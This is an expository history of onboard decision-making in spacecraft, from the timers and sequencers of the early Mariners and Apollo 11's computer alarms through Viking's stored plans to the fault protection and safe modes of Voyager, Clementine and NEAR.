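# Onboard Decision-Making in Space Exploration: A History from the First Sequencers to the Perseverance Rover

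## Why spacecraft must make some decisions themselves

Onboard autonomy is the ability of a spacecraft to choose its own actions from what it senses, without waiting for instructions from Earth. Spacecraft in the 1960s had hardly any, and relied on timers and simple sequencers to set off stored commands at fixed times. Since October 2023, software on NASA's Perseverance rover has scheduled the rover's day on Mars. Between those dates, engineers built programs that respond to faults, land probes, steer rovers around rocks and pick targets for instruments. But people on Earth still make most of the decisions. In *Autonomy for Space Robots*, a review from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), the NASA centre that runs the Mars rovers, Nesnas, Fesq and Volpe (2021) found that spacecraft depend largely on them to assess a situation and plan the next step. Spacecraft first began making their own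 decisions where they were too far from Earth to wait for instructions.

### Delay, contact and data

Mars is on average 140 million miles (about 225 million km) from Earth, according to NASA. A radio signal, travelling at the speed of light, takes about 12.5 minutes to cover that distance. The delay changes as the planets move. At their greatest separation, which Universe Today's *Distance from Earth to Mars* puts at 401 million km, it is a little over 22 minutes. In July 2018, when Mars came unusually close, at 57.6 million km, it was just over three minutes. *Spacecraft event time vs. Earth receive time*, from the European Space Agency (ESA), explains that ESA's controllers keep two times for every event, when it happens at the spacecraft and when they hear about it.

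Perseverance's descent lasted about seven minutes, from the top of the atmosphere at nearly 20,000 km/h to a standstill on the ground, according to NASA JPL's *Perseverance Rover's Entry, Descent and Landing Profile*. When Mars is at its average distance, a signal takes 12.5 minutes to reach Earth. If a spacecraft sent a signal as it entered the atmosphere and a controller answered instantly, the command would arrive 25 minutes after entry, 18 minutes after the landing had ended. On the day Perseverance landed, 18 February 2021, the one-way delay was 11 minutes 22 seconds, according to NASASpaceflight's *NASA, Perseverance in epicly successful entry, descent, and landing at Jezero Crater* (2021), so the rover had been on the ground for about four minutes when news of its entry reached Earth. Even in July 2018, when Mars was much closer, the round trip took about 6 minutes 24 seconds, so controllers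 who responded instantly could have intervened only in the last half-minute of such a descent.

A landing is a critical sequence, a set of actions that the spacecraft must complete on time even if something fails. The spacecraft cannot pause the landing to wait for instructions from Earth.

A spacecraft would need some autonomy even if radio signals arrived instantly, because for much of the time it has no link to Earth. During the last two minutes of its descent, Perseverance was mostly below the Martian horizon as seen from Earth and had to communicate through two orbiters, as NASA JPL's *The Mars Relay Network Connects Us to NASA's Martian Explorers* describes. On the surface, the rover sends 99.9% of its science data through orbiters, by NASA JPL's count, and each of the regular relay orbiters passes over only two to four times a day. Longer blackouts occur when the Sun is between Earth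 and Mars. ECSS's *Space segment operability* (2025), a standard that ESA, national space agencies and European industry maintain together, therefore requires a spacecraft to carry on its normal work without contact for a set period. For deep-space missions, that period is typically ten days plus the longest such blackout.

The link also carries little data when it is available. From February to May 2026, according to NASA, about 2,228 megabits a day passed through ESA's Trace Gas Orbiter, 851 through the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter and 107 through Mars Odyssey. The total, roughly 400 megabytes a day, had to cover science and everything that people on Earth needed to see before they could plan. A fourth orbiter, MAVEN, carried nearly 900 megabits a day through 2025 but nothing from February to May 2026. *Advancing the Scientific Frontier with Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Amini, Azari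 and colleagues, 2020) points out that planning on Earth requires a lot of data, because planners need wide images and maps of the surroundings.

So the comparison that matters is between two timescales. One is the time people need to receive data, understand it, choose and send commands; the other is the time in which the situation changes. Nesnas and colleagues name three conditions that must all hold before autonomy becomes a requirement:

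- Something changes, in the surroundings or in the spacecraft itself: a wind on Saturn's moon Titan, say, or a failing part.
- People could not have predicted the change well enough to write the response in advance.
- The response has to come before the next exchange with Earth.

A rover that starts to slip on a steep slope meets all three, but a probe that approaches an asteroid over several weeks usually does not, because its controllers can refine their estimates of the asteroid's shape and motion between steps.

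The argument for giving spacecraft no more autonomy than these conditions demand assumes that people can predict roughly what their commands will do, and that the mission has the time, power and bandwidth to wait for them. Nesnas and colleagues call the argument reasonable and give three points in its favor: Cassini, which orbited Saturn, did superb work with people making the decisions; a delay of a few hours is tolerable at most places in the solar system; and no onboard computer can match a large team of specialists on Earth. But neither assumption would hold for a lander on Jupiter's moon Europa, which would have a short life and an unknown surface to dig in. Nor would they hold for Intrepid, a proposed Moon rover, even though the light delay there is trivial. Intrepid would have to drive 1,800 km in four years and place instruments on the ground hundreds of times, with so little communication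 time that it would have to do most of this alone.

### A rover meets a rock

Engineers describe a spacecraft's work as a cycle: it takes sensor readings, estimates what they mean, decides what to do, and acts, which changes the next readings. People on Earth can do part of this work, and most of the history of onboard decision-making is about which part they do and which part the spacecraft does.

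Suppose a rover is driving towards an outcrop and a rock lies in its way. The first step is sensing. The cameras have to be on Mars, but either a person or software can choose where they point and whether to take another picture. The next step, estimation, uses the pictures to work out how tall the rock is, how far away it is, and where the rover is. The rover's own calculation of its position, speed, orientation and condition is called its state estimate. Engineers can correct this estimate using downloaded images, or the onboard computer can correct it alone. Then a person or the software decides whether to go left, go right, drive over the rock or stop. To carry out that decision, engineers can specify each turn and each metre of driving, or they can send a destination and leave the turns to the rover.

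Nesnas and colleagues observe that spacecraft mostly do the acting in this cycle, while people on Earth do most of the perceiving and deciding. In this arrangement, called ground-in-the-loop operation, people examine the data and approve the next step before the spacecraft takes it. The rover must stop in front of the rock, wait for an orbiter, send pictures, and then wait while people confer and send commands. The 12.5 minutes of light travel may be the shortest of these delays.

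Ground staff and rovers often share decisions. Staff may study images from orbit, mark where the rover may drive and where it must not, and let it find its own way between the rocks in the permitted areas. Nesnas and colleagues compare this to a parent guarding a child's first steps.

People usually instruct a spacecraft with a command sequence, a list of commands written on Earth that the spacecraft executes at set times or in a set order. Such a list keeps a spacecraft busy for days or weeks, according to ESA's *Adventures in time and space*. Cassini and the Jupiter orbiter Galileo could run for up to 14 days between contacts. Command sequences suit orbiters and flybys because gravity is predictable, so a good plan generally stays good for several days. They suit rovers less well, because the movement of wheels on sand is harder to predict.

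The alternative is goal-based commanding, in which operators give the spacecraft a goal and its software plans the steps. Instead of forty drive commands, the rover receives something like "reach the outcrop by 15:00 with the battery at least 40% full".

Software that pursues goals is harder to test than software that follows a fixed list of commands. Before launch, engineers verify that the software meets its specification and validate that the specification is right for the mission. If the specification requires a rover to stop before every rock taller than 20 cm, software that does so passes verification, but it fails validation if the real danger at the landing site is soft sand. A team can rehearse a fixed sequence almost line by line, but a program that picks its own steps may produce a combination that nobody rehearsed, so the team also needs some argument for why untested combinations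 are safe.

### A scale of autonomy

ECSS grades the autonomy of routine operations in four levels.

| Level | How the spacecraft carries out its mission | Functions this requires |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Under control from the ground, with a limited onboard capability for safety | Real-time control from the ground; stored commands for safety matters only |
| E2 | By executing operations that people on the ground have planned in advance | An onboard scheduler that stores commands and releases them later |
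| E3 | By adapting its operations onboard | Responses to events; control procedures that run onboard |
| E4 | By pursuing goals | Replanning of the mission onboard to meet the goals |

At E1, operators would drive the rover by hand from Earth, which the signal delay rules out on Mars. At E2, the rover follows a stored list of drive commands, which includes no response to the rock if it was missing from the planners' map. At E3, an onboard check detects, for example, that the rover is tilting too far, and starts a stored procedure to stop, take a picture and wait. At E4, the rover is given the outcrop as a goal. It plots a new route around the rock and, if the detour takes an extra half-hour, reschedules the rest of its afternoon.

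The scale does not cover faults, which ECSS addresses in separate requirements. A spacecraft that never goes beyond E2 in routine operations may still have elaborate fault protection, the software and hardware that detect faults and respond to them. The most drastic response is usually a safe mode, in which the spacecraft maintains only what it needs to survive until controllers on the ground can intervene.

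This way of grading machines goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on how people and computers could share control of remote underwater vehicles. Its ten levels of automation became the standard reference. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) reprints the short version that most engineers know, though it criticises the whole idea of levels. At level 1 the human does everything. At level 5 the computer carries out its own suggestion if the human approves, at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto, and at level 7 it acts and then reports. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human.

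Sheridan and Verplank graded a single decision by who has the last word on it, whereas the ECSS levels grade the kind of instruction that a spacecraft can carry out. Distance also limits the use of the older scale, a problem that Sheridan and Verplank had less reason to worry about with tethered submersibles. At Mars's average distance, a level 6 veto needs a window of at least 25 minutes for the proposal to reach Earth and the answer to come back. For more urgent decisions, the middle levels of the scale are unusable, and controllers can only approve an action beforehand or hear about it afterwards.

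### Able to decide, allowed to decide

The word "autonomy" covers both what a machine is able to decide and what its operators permit it to decide. Johnson and colleagues separate self-sufficiency, which is getting by without help, from self-directedness, which is freedom from outside control. They illustrate self-directedness with a machine that lacked it, a Mars rover that NASA's engineers kept under tight control.

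*Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2025) sets out another scale for spacecraft. At Level 2, the onboard software can forecast risks and devise ways to reduce them, but the ground has to start any action. At Level 3, the spacecraft may act on its plans for faults and risks without approval, but it must still submit plans for the mission as a whole. The two levels differ in risk handling mainly in what the spacecraft is permitted to do, so a team could in principle move a spacecraft from Level 2 to Level 3 without making its software more capable.

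ECSS sets engineering requirements for what a spacecraft may do on its own. Ground operators must be able to switch each autonomous function on or off individually. In normal operation, a function they have switched off must stay off until they switch it on again. They must also be able to read the values that any autonomous function uses, and the spacecraft must report every significant action it takes. The spacecraft may put itself into safe mode, but the ground controls its recovery. Nesnas and colleagues note that teams also often disable or restrict fault protection during critical events because they fear an unexpected response might ruin the mission.

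A team on Earth can control a spacecraft only as well as the communication link allows. During a landing, the team cannot take back the decisions it has delegated, so it must decide before the descent begins whether to trust the spacecraft with them.

### One vehicle, no repairs

Errors in a spacecraft's software are harder to correct than those in most software. A planetary mission usually has one vehicle, and no mechanic can reach it. Engineers can often send it new software, but only if it still has power and a working radio, and an update cannot rescue a rover that has driven off a ledge. Each mission also takes a large team years of work, and good launch opportunities for Mars come only about every two years. Nesnas and colleagues find the resulting caution about autonomy understandable. They say missions adopt it when they cannot meet their objectives without it, and that the promise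 of more science in the same time seldom outweighs a perceived increase in risk.

Caution can also delay a mission, which is easier to overlook because nothing breaks. NASA's Dawn probe travelled to the dwarf planet Ceres on an electric engine that had to thrust almost continuously. Amini and colleagues report that four days of missed thrust delayed its first planned orbit there by 26 days.

When managers choose between an old method and a new one, they give great weight to flight heritage, a record of earlier successful use in space, and demand less evidence before reusing a method that has it. This is a sensible rule of thumb, since no test chamber reproduces Mars, but a new method cannot earn a record without flying and struggles to get a flight without a record. Amini and colleagues quote a complaint from ESA's experience with OPS-SAT, a small satellite for trying out new software: "Time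 after time projects settle for reuse rather than innovation." Their white paper argues for more investment in autonomy, so one would expect it to stress the obstacles. But it also reports that autonomous functions that had already flown and worked well were still not in regular use on later missions, which heritage alone does not explain.

A system's flight record can also make it seem more reliable than it would be at a new destination. A landing system that has worked on Mars did so in an atmosphere that its designers had modelled using measurements from earlier missions. That record is much weaker evidence that the system would work on Europa, where the best surface images available in 2021 showed nothing smaller than about six metres across.

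## Timers, sequencers and the first landing computers, 1962 to 1976

JPL's engineers had eleven months to build Mariner 2 and almost no flight experience to draw on, since no probe had yet sent back measurements from close to another planet. They borrowed parts from the Ranger Moon probes and had time for only minimal testing of anything new. The spacecraft flew past Venus in December 1962. A unit called the Central Computer and Sequencer, which was mostly a clock despite its name, controlled the spacecraft's timing.

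### A clock on the way to Venus

The sequencer had three programs, for launch, course correction and encounter. Its crystal oscillator ticked 307,200 times a second, and circuits divided the signal into slower pulses for different jobs. One pulse a minute timed the launch sequence. The sequencer released the solar panels 44 minutes after liftoff and switched on the attitude control system at 60 minutes. One pulse a second timed the turns for a course correction. A pulse every 3.3 hours counted up to the 167th hour, when the spacecraft began to point its antenna at Earth.

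A separate system kept Mariner 2 facing the Sun. Whenever the spacecraft drifted nearly one degree off, gas jets fired for about a fiftieth of a second and started it swinging slowly back. Unlike the sequencer, which only counted time, this system used feedback, the simplest form of the cycle of sensing and acting.

People made the larger decisions. The launch had left Mariner 2 on a path that would miss Venus by 375,000 km, too far for its instruments. Before correcting the path, controllers noticed that the sensor meant to track Earth gave a brightness reading more typical of the Moon, so they waited until they knew which it was tracking. On 4 September they sent the sizes of two turns and one change in speed, about 31 metres per second, and then a command to begin. The spacecraft rolled for 51 seconds, pitched for 13 minutes and fired its engine for 27.8 seconds.

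Shortly before the encounter, the sequencer missed some of its pulses for the first time, and it never started the encounter program. Controllers had expected this and prepared a backup command. The Goldstone station in California sent it at 5:35 a.m. Pacific time on 14 December, and the signal took a little over three minutes to travel 58 million km. The instruments then began to scan, and the spacecraft passed Venus just before noon. The survey lasted 42 minutes, according to mission data that Solarviews reproduces. The rescue worked because a flyby leaves controllers time to intervene; they sent this command more than six hours before the closest approach.

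### A program that could change in flight

The next Mariners carried much the same device. Scull, in *Mariner Mars 1969 Navigation, Guidance, and Control*, explains that engineers wired the series of events into it before launch. Afterwards, controllers could change only the length of the turns, the size of the course correction and when it began.

Mariners 6 and 7 flew past Mars in the summer of 1969. The platform that pointed their instruments had grown from 9 kg to 59 kg, according to the NASA history on Solarviews, and scientists wanted to aim it in a series of directions during the short pass. JPL therefore added a small programmable computer and kept the old sequencer for course corrections. The computer's memory held 128 words of 22 bits, or about 350 bytes. A word could contain an instruction, or an event and the time at which to trigger it. Controllers could read back any word and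 rewrite any or all of them by radio.

During a course correction, the sequencer and the computer ran at the same time and the spacecraft compared their outputs. If they differed, it abandoned the manoeuvre and turned back to its reference points, the Sun and the star Canopus. Chris Jones, a chief engineer at JPL, described a check of this kind to Vice as aborting the burn and trying again. Amini and colleagues credit timed sequences and retries on these Mariners, and on Viking, with reducing risk. According to Scull, though, only the abort was automatic. People studied the telemetry, worked out which unit was at fault, and could then order a second attempt with the other one.

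The new memory proved useful before either spacecraft reached Mars. Whenever a jolt shook one of them, bright particles, probably dust, drifted past the sensor that tracked Canopus, and the team worried that the sensor would lose the star during the flyby. They reprogrammed both computers to warm up the gyroscopes, disconnect the star tracker and steer by gyroscope for several hours near the planet. The stored program could also run the whole encounter if the radio link for commands failed. Scull described this plan in June 1969, before the flybys, when it was still untested.

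But this flexibility did not reduce the work on Earth. By 17 June, Mariner 6 had received 575 radio commands, more than all the earlier Mariners combined. When an automatic adjustment of the star tracker failed, controllers used some of these commands to improvise an attempt to steer by the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small neighbouring galaxy. The cloud was too diffuse, and after several hours the spacecraft drifted off it towards a nearby star.

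### The dust storm of 1971

In November 1971, Mariner 9 became the first spacecraft to orbit Mars. It carried a larger version of the same computer, with 512 words of memory, according to the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's *Development and Testing of the Central Computer and Sequencer* (1971). When Mariner 9 arrived, dust covered all of the planet except the tops of a few tall mountains. Two Soviet spacecraft, Mars 2 and Mars 3, each with an orbiter and a lander, arrived within the next three weeks.

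The usual comparison is between a flexible American spacecraft, Mariner 9, and two rigid Soviet ones. Mariner 9 was flexible but not autonomous. Controllers on Earth saw the dust and, according to NASA, commanded the spacecraft to wait until the dust settled. By the end of its mission, it had returned more than 7,300 pictures. The team had already revised its plan once, after Mariner 9's twin, Mariner 8, failed at launch. Astronomy (2021) reports that the revised plan covered almost everything the two spacecraft were meant to do together.

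The historian Matthew Shindell told Inverse that the Soviet orbiters took a preprogrammed series of photographs on film and used up their shots before the storm lifted. Astronomy describes the pictures, 60 in all, as poor and obscured by dust. But both orbiters also returned data on temperature, gravity and magnetic fields for three months, so the fixed program spoiled the photography but left much of the science intact. Mars 3 also made few close passes, because its engine shut down early and left it in an orbit lasting nearly 13 days.

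StarDate's *Mars 2* (2021) says that Mars 2 and Mars 3 both had instructions to release their landers shortly before arrival. A lander released on approach goes straight into the atmosphere, so new commands alone would not have given the Soviet teams Mariner 9's option of waiting in orbit, unless the spacecraft could also have carried their landers into orbit. Mars 2's lander crashed. Mars 3's reached the surface but transmitted for only about 20 seconds.

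Another explanation for the Mars 2 crash is that the spacecraft calculated its own final course correction incorrectly and sent the lander in so steeply that it hit the ground before its parachute could open. If so, the crash was a very early failure of onboard autonomy, and "fixed program" is a poor description of a spacecraft that did some of its own navigation. However, Scientific American's *The Great Martian Storm of ’71* says it is unclear exactly what went wrong, and StarDate suggests that the storm may have been responsible, so it would be unwise to base any general lesson about autonomy on this crash.

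### Landing by radar

A timer can start an instrument near Venus, but it cannot land a spacecraft softly. A small error in the expected height or speed would make the engines fire too early or too late, and the error would grow during the descent. NASA's Surveyor landers, the first of which reached the Moon in June 1966, used closed-loop control, which means they continuously measured their motion and adjusted their engines to correct it.

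Surveyor approached the Moon at about 2.6 km per second. Controllers on Earth had already set the direction it would point and the delay between a radar signal and ignition. When the radar detected the surface at the chosen distance, the delay began, and a solid-fuel rocket then removed most of the speed. That rocket could not be throttled, so three smaller engines removed the remaining speed and corrected the error it left. Radar measured the lander's height and its speed in each direction, and onboard electronics compared these with a stored profile of the intended speed at each height. If the lander was falling too fast, the engines pushed harder, and if it was drifting sideways, it tilted to cancel the drift. The engines cut off a few metres above the surface, and the lander dropped the rest of the way.

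A radio signal needs about 2.6 seconds to go to the Moon and back. Surveyor was travelling at roughly 100 metres per second when the small engines took over, fast enough to fall 260 metres in that time, so nobody on Earth could have worked the throttle. Five of the seven Surveyors landed successfully. The method depended heavily on its measurements. When Surveyor 3's radar lost track of the surface near the end, the engines kept running, and the lander bounced twice before it settled.

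The loop controlled only the lander's descent. People had chosen the landing site, and the radar could not distinguish a smooth plain from a field of boulders.

### Five alarms above the Moon

Apollo's lunar module made a radar-guided descent with two astronauts and a programmable computer aboard. The computer, from the MIT Instrumentation Laboratory, had about 36,000 words of permanent memory and 2,000 of erasable memory.

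The lunar module computer's software wrongly shut down an engine on the module's first flight, an uncrewed test in Earth orbit in January 1968. *Tales from the Lunar Module Guidance Computer* (Eyles, 2004), written by one of the programmers, explains why. A routine checked for thrust a set time after ignition and shut the engine down if there was too little. Shortly before the flight, the team had decided to let propellant into the system later than usual because a valve might leak, which made the engine slow to start. Nobody told the programmers, who could easily have lengthened the wait, so the routine shut down a working engine. Controllers in Houston then turned off the computer and carried out the main tests from the ground.

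The more famous trouble, during Apollo 11's descent on 20 July 1969, involved how the computer shared its time among jobs. Hal Laning, who designed the system, had rejected fixed time slots because they fail as soon as one task overruns its slot. He gave each job a priority instead. The computer always ran the most urgent job and suspended the others, keeping the state of each in one of eight small blocks of memory. Jobs with heavier mathematics also needed one of five larger blocks.

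The biggest job started every two seconds. It updated the lander's position and speed, worked out the steering, set the throttle and refreshed the displays. Because it took so long, it had a low priority, which let short, urgent jobs interrupt it.

The overload began with a second radar, which the astronauts would need only later, to rejoin the command module. They had it switched on during the descent, as their procedures required. The radar's electronics and the computer used electrical signals of the same frequency, but a document written years earlier did not require the signals' peaks to line up. The mismatch produced a stream of false pulses that registered as changes in the antenna's angle. Each pulse took the computer 11.7 microseconds to count, and together they took about 13% of its time.

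The programmers had left just over 15% of the computer's time spare early in the descent. This fell to about 13% once the landing radar was supplying data. When Buzz Aldrin called up an extra display to compare the radar's altitude with the computer's, it fell to 10% or less, and the computer no longer had enough time for all its work. The job scheduled every two seconds was still unfinished when its next copy was due to start. Each unfinished copy kept its blocks of memory, and eventually there were none left. The computer showed alarm 1202, meaning it had run out of small blocks, and restarted itself.

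The programmers had prepared for a restart at this point. A year earlier, NASA had asked them to make it possible to turn the computer off and on again in mid-landing without disturbing the flight. Important jobs therefore recorded waypoints as they ran, and after a restart each resumed from its latest waypoint. The computer kept only the newest copy of the two-second job and discarded the unfinished ones. It also dropped jobs that the programmers had not marked as essential, including Aldrin's display. This relieved the overload until he called up the display again and a second 1202 alarm followed.

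Lower down, the restarts were less effective. The software now had to let Neil Armstrong move the landing point, which left less than 10% of the computer's capacity to spare even without optional displays. Three more alarms came within 40 seconds, one of them a 1201, for the larger blocks. Each restart cleared the backlog, but there was nothing left to drop, so the backlog built up again. Monash Lens' *Koos control* (2019) explains the alarms as the computer shedding low-priority tasks, which fits the first two much better than the last three. The alarms ended because Armstrong took over control of the lander's orientation about 200 metres up, to fly past a rocky crater, and this lightened the load on the computer.

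Adler (1998), in *Apollo 11 Program Alarms*, gives a different cause. Adler, who worked alongside Eyles, recalled that the computer kept scheduling needless jobs to process the radar's data. Eyles attributes the lost time to the counting of pulses, which happened outside the scheduled jobs. Eyles's account is fuller and rests partly on tests after the flight by Grumman, the lander's builder, which measured a loss of computer time of up to 13.36% and saw similar alarms at that rate.

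The computer could restart itself but could not judge whether the landing should continue. That decision fell to Steve Bales, a 26-year-old guidance officer in Houston, and the specialists supporting him. About two weeks earlier, flight controllers had made the wrong call on similar alarms in a simulation. Gene Kranz, the flight director, told the journalist Jim Clash that he sent the team back to work overnight to learn what the alarms meant. Jack Garman, one of the specialists, listed the alarms and the right response to each. The response to a 1202 was to continue, unless it came too often or the lander strayed from its path. Half a minute after the first alarm, Houston told the crew to go on. In Purdue University's *Stephen Bales, 26 year old Guido for Apollo 11*, Michael Collins, who was listening from orbit in the command module, recalls that he was still looking for 1202 in his checklist.

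People on Earth could take thirty seconds to think because the Moon is close. Elsewhere in the descent, the software checked that the landing radar's readings were reasonable, but it could not use them until the crew and Houston had approved. Although the landing was safe, Armstrong said afterwards that the alarms had kept the crew's attention inside the cockpit when the astronauts should have been studying the landing site. The historian David Mindell later wrote a book, *Digital Apollo*, about how pilots and computers shared control.

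### Driving from Crimea

The short signal delay to the Moon also made it possible for operators on Earth to drive a rover there. In 1960 NASA had planned such a rover, Prospector, which would roam the surface "as directed from Earth", according to NASA's *Cart before the Horse*. Prospector never flew, but the Soviet Union landed a rover driven from Earth, Lunokhod 1, in November 1970.

A crew of five, including a driver and a navigator, operated Lunokhod from a station in Crimea. They watched still television pictures, which arrived several seconds apart, and sent commands to move, turn or stop. The rover stopped automatically if it tilted too far, but otherwise the crew judged the terrain and chose its movements. It covered about 10.5 km, and Lunokhod 2 covered about 39 km in 1973.

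At 1 km/h, a rover travels about 70 cm in the 2.6 seconds a signal takes to reach the Moon and return. The slow picture rate made the actual delay longer, but a careful driver could allow for it. On Mars at its average distance, the same rover would travel more than 400 metres before a command to stop could reach it. Lunokhod's success, although good evidence for remote driving on the Moon, was therefore almost no evidence that a rover could be driven the same way on Mars.

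### Viking and the stored mission

NASA's two Viking spacecraft, which reached Mars in 1976, carried their landers into orbit before releasing them, so the team could examine the landing sites first, which the Soviet missions had not allowed. The team had hoped to land Viking 1 on 4 July, but pictures from orbit showed that the site was rougher than expected, and they spent more than two weeks finding another.

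The lander separated and began its descent on 20 July. Its signal took about 19 minutes to reach Earth, so controllers could not approve the radar data or decide how to respond to an alarm during the landing. A heat shield slowed the lander first, then a parachute. For roughly the last kilometre and a half, three engines slowed it under the control of a computer that used radar measurements of height and speed. Surveyor had used the same principle to land on the Moon, but without an atmosphere to pass through.

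The orbiters' cameras could not show individual boulders, and neither Viking lander could detect hazards during descent. Mars landers did not begin to address this problem until 2021. Viking 1 landed about eight metres from a rock some two metres across, which could have wrecked it. Viking 2 landed in September with one leg apparently on a rock, and stood tilted by about eight degrees for the rest of its mission. The descent system performed well both times, but the safe landings were partly due to luck and did not show that the sites were safe.

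The team also gave each lander's computer a complete set of instructions for its first weeks on the surface, which it could carry out even if no command from Earth arrived. Viking 1 began its first photograph, of its own footpad, about 25 seconds after touchdown, before anyone on Earth knew it had landed. Commands did get through, and the team replaced the stored plan with new ones as they learned what was around the lander. Without new commands, the lander could still have taken pictures, recorded the weather and dug for samples at set times, but the team had written those instructions without having seen the ground where it would dig.

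## Fault protection and safe mode, 1977 to 2004

Viking's landers carried a stored plan in case no command reached them. The two Voyager spacecraft, launched toward Jupiter and Saturn in August and September 1977, also carried software that could identify a part as faulty and switch to a spare. Fault protection of this kind was the first broad authority engineers gave spacecraft. The automatic abort on the 1969 Mariners covered only course corrections, whereas fault protection can run for years and interrupt almost anything else a spacecraft is doing.

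### From a bad reading to a safe mode

Fault protection begins with monitors, routines that compare a measurement with a limit called a threshold. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), which builds spacecraft for NASA, wrote its monitors as if-then rules, as Cancro (2010) explains in *APL Spacecraft Autonomy*. For each rule on ACE, a solar observatory launched in 1997, the designer chose a measurement, a comparison such as "greater than A" or "outside the range A to B", a command, and the number of times the comparison had to be true before the command was sent.

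Engineers call this last setting a persistence counter. If a rule checks a voltage once a second and must find it too low five times in a row before responding, a brief electrical glitch does not trigger a response, but a real failure goes unanswered for about five seconds. Designers have to balance the risk of false alarms against delay, and they first choose the settings before seeing how the spacecraft behaves in flight.

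A common first response to a fault is to switch to a redundant unit, such as a second gyroscope or computer. If the trouble continues or threatens the spacecraft's survival, the software puts the spacecraft into safe mode. Engineers rank the responses so that a serious fault can interrupt the handling of a minor one, and some spacecraft have several ranked safe modes. NEAR, an APL probe to the asteroid Eros, had an upper safe mode that kept its solar panels towards the Sun and an antenna towards Earth. If the panels did not face the Sun within 300 seconds, NEAR dropped to a more basic mode that put sunlight first. *The NEAR Rendezvous Burn Anomaly of December 1998* (Hoffman, Ebert and colleagues, 1999) explains that the spacecraft could move itself to a lower mode, but only people were supposed to move it up again.

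A spacecraft in safe mode still has to perform some tasks. Radiation around Jupiter repeatedly put Galileo into safe mode. Amini and colleagues credit the spacecraft's "smart safing" with holding an orientation that protected the instruments from heat and cold while operators had no control.

A spacecraft waiting for help from Earth cannot receive it if its radio receiver has failed, and its software cannot distinguish a failed receiver from a period when Earth sends no commands. Engineers therefore add a command-loss timer that restarts with every command from Earth. If the timer runs out, the software acts as though the receiver has failed and tries the spare. Controllers have to keep restarting the timer even when they have nothing else to send.

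### Voyager 2's first year

Voyager 2's fault protection caused alarm before the spacecraft had left its rocket. NASA's *Voyager Gyro Swap During Launch Phase (1977)* (1996) records that the team had left the protection logic on during launch, when it was not needed, and that brief disturbances in the gyroscope readings made the spacecraft switch repeatedly between gyroscopes. Ed Stone, the mission's chief scientist, attributed the problem to the rocket's shaking in a documentary that Business Insider quotes. AmericaSpace's *A Troubled Start to a Triumphant Mission* (2014) adds that the spacecraft separated from the booster's final stage too quickly and then switched to its backup attitude control system. The rocket's Centaur upper stage was still steering, so the mission survived without help from Earth. Limits that suit cruise can be much too tight for launch, and NASA's recorded lesson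 was to keep false inputs away from the protection logic.

The more serious trouble came in April 1978. According to *Voyager 2* (1997), a chronology on a blog, nobody had sent the spacecraft a message for over a week, at a time when the project manager was also working on Galileo. The command-loss timer ran out, and Voyager 2 switched from its working main receiver to the backup, which had a shorted capacitor and could no longer follow changes in a signal's frequency. The main receiver failed completely when the radio switched back to it.

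Controllers could not order another switch because the spacecraft had no working receiver connected. They had to wait about a week for the timer to run out again and reconnect the backup. The same timer had caused the crisis by responding to a lapse on Earth as if the spacecraft had a fault.

Ever since, controllers have had to work out the narrow band of frequencies that the backup receiver will accept. In December 2009 they sent Voyager 2 seven commands to restart the timer, stepping the frequency by half a hertz each time, and the spacecraft received three. Controllers also prepared for the loss of the last receiver. Green's *Backup mission load* describes a stored program that would have made a minimum set of observations at Jupiter and Saturn without further commands. After the Jupiter flyby, the team replaced it with one for Saturn and Uranus, which Voyager 2 would reach in 1986. The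 *Voyager 30 Year Plan*, written for the long cruise after the planets, keeps both the fault protection and a similar backup program.

Voyager 1's fault protection was still active in October 2024, when the spacecraft fell silent. Engineers believe the system had switched it to a weaker transmitter last used in 1981, according to *Voyager 1 spacecraft phones home* (2024). They sent a command to that transmitter on 22 October and regained contact two days later.

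### When stopping is the wrong response

A spacecraft between planets can usually stop work for several days without much harm, but one that stops its braking burn at a planet may fly past and never return. Engineers therefore design the software to continue through critical sequences, such as this burn or a landing, instead of stopping at a fault as it usually would. It tolerates minor faults, switches to spare units if necessary, and resumes from the last completed step. Apollo 11's computer restarted in this way during the descent to the Moon. Reeves (1997) recalls in *What really happened on Mars?* that the team behind Mars Pathfinder, which landed in 1997, built and tested its ability to go through several resets in the Martian atmosphere.

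It is hard to decide which faults justify stopping. Continuing is not always safer, because an engine that pushes a spacecraft sideways may do more damage the longer it runs. The decision also depends on whether there will be another chance. NEAR's planners had prepared a second attempt at its first rendezvous burn for the following day, so it was reasonable to let the software abort the first attempt.

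### Clementine, NEAR and the loss of fuel

Clementine, an American probe that had mapped the Moon, lost its fuel on 7 May 1994. Hoffman and colleagues explain that its control processor wrongly held thrusters open for 11 minutes. Software timers should have limited each firing to a tenth of a second, but they contained an undetected bug. Without fuel, Clementine never made its planned flyby of the asteroid Geographos.

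NEAR's designers put the timers into hardware. A circuit shut off each thruster after 20 or 40 milliseconds unless the software repeated its command, so one stuck command could not drain the tanks. But the circuit did not protect against software that kept sending new commands.

On 20 December 1998, NEAR ignited its main engine for a planned 15-minute burn. The engine gave its normal starting jolt, and the accelerometers registered a sideways acceleration of probably more than 0.15 metres per second squared, above the limit of 0.10. The software averaged only four readings, taken over a few hundredths of a second, so it shut down the engine before the jolt had time to fade.

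A similar jolt had occurred in July 1997, the only other time the engine had fired. Santo (2002), in *NEAR Spacecraft Flight System Performance*, says that the team took it for a measurement error. The spacecraft was 10% heavier then, and Santo calls it luck that the jolt stayed under the limit.

The abort alone would have done little harm. However, the list of commands that followed it lacked the one that switched steering from the thrusters back to the reaction wheels, spinning wheels that turn a spacecraft without using fuel. The thrusters had already started a turn that the wheels could not stop in time, so NEAR turned too far and pointed past the Sun. The software then warmed up the thrusters to remove the excess spin. When the first of these corrections ended, the large thrusters were still controlling the steering, and they fired for a few seconds, adding spin again.

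One safety rule switched NEAR to its other attitude computer whenever a correction lasted more than 300 seconds. After five switches the rule reached its limit and no longer took effect, and later corrections ran for as long as 1,000 seconds. Altogether the spacecraft made 15 corrections, fired its thrusters thousands of times and lost 29 kg of fuel, probably most of it during those later corrections. Controllers had no signal from it for 27 hours, then found it in its lowest safe mode, stable and with a full battery.

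A radio signal took 20 minutes 42 seconds to reach Earth. Even if the link had held and controllers had answered the abort instantly, their command would have arrived during the first correction.

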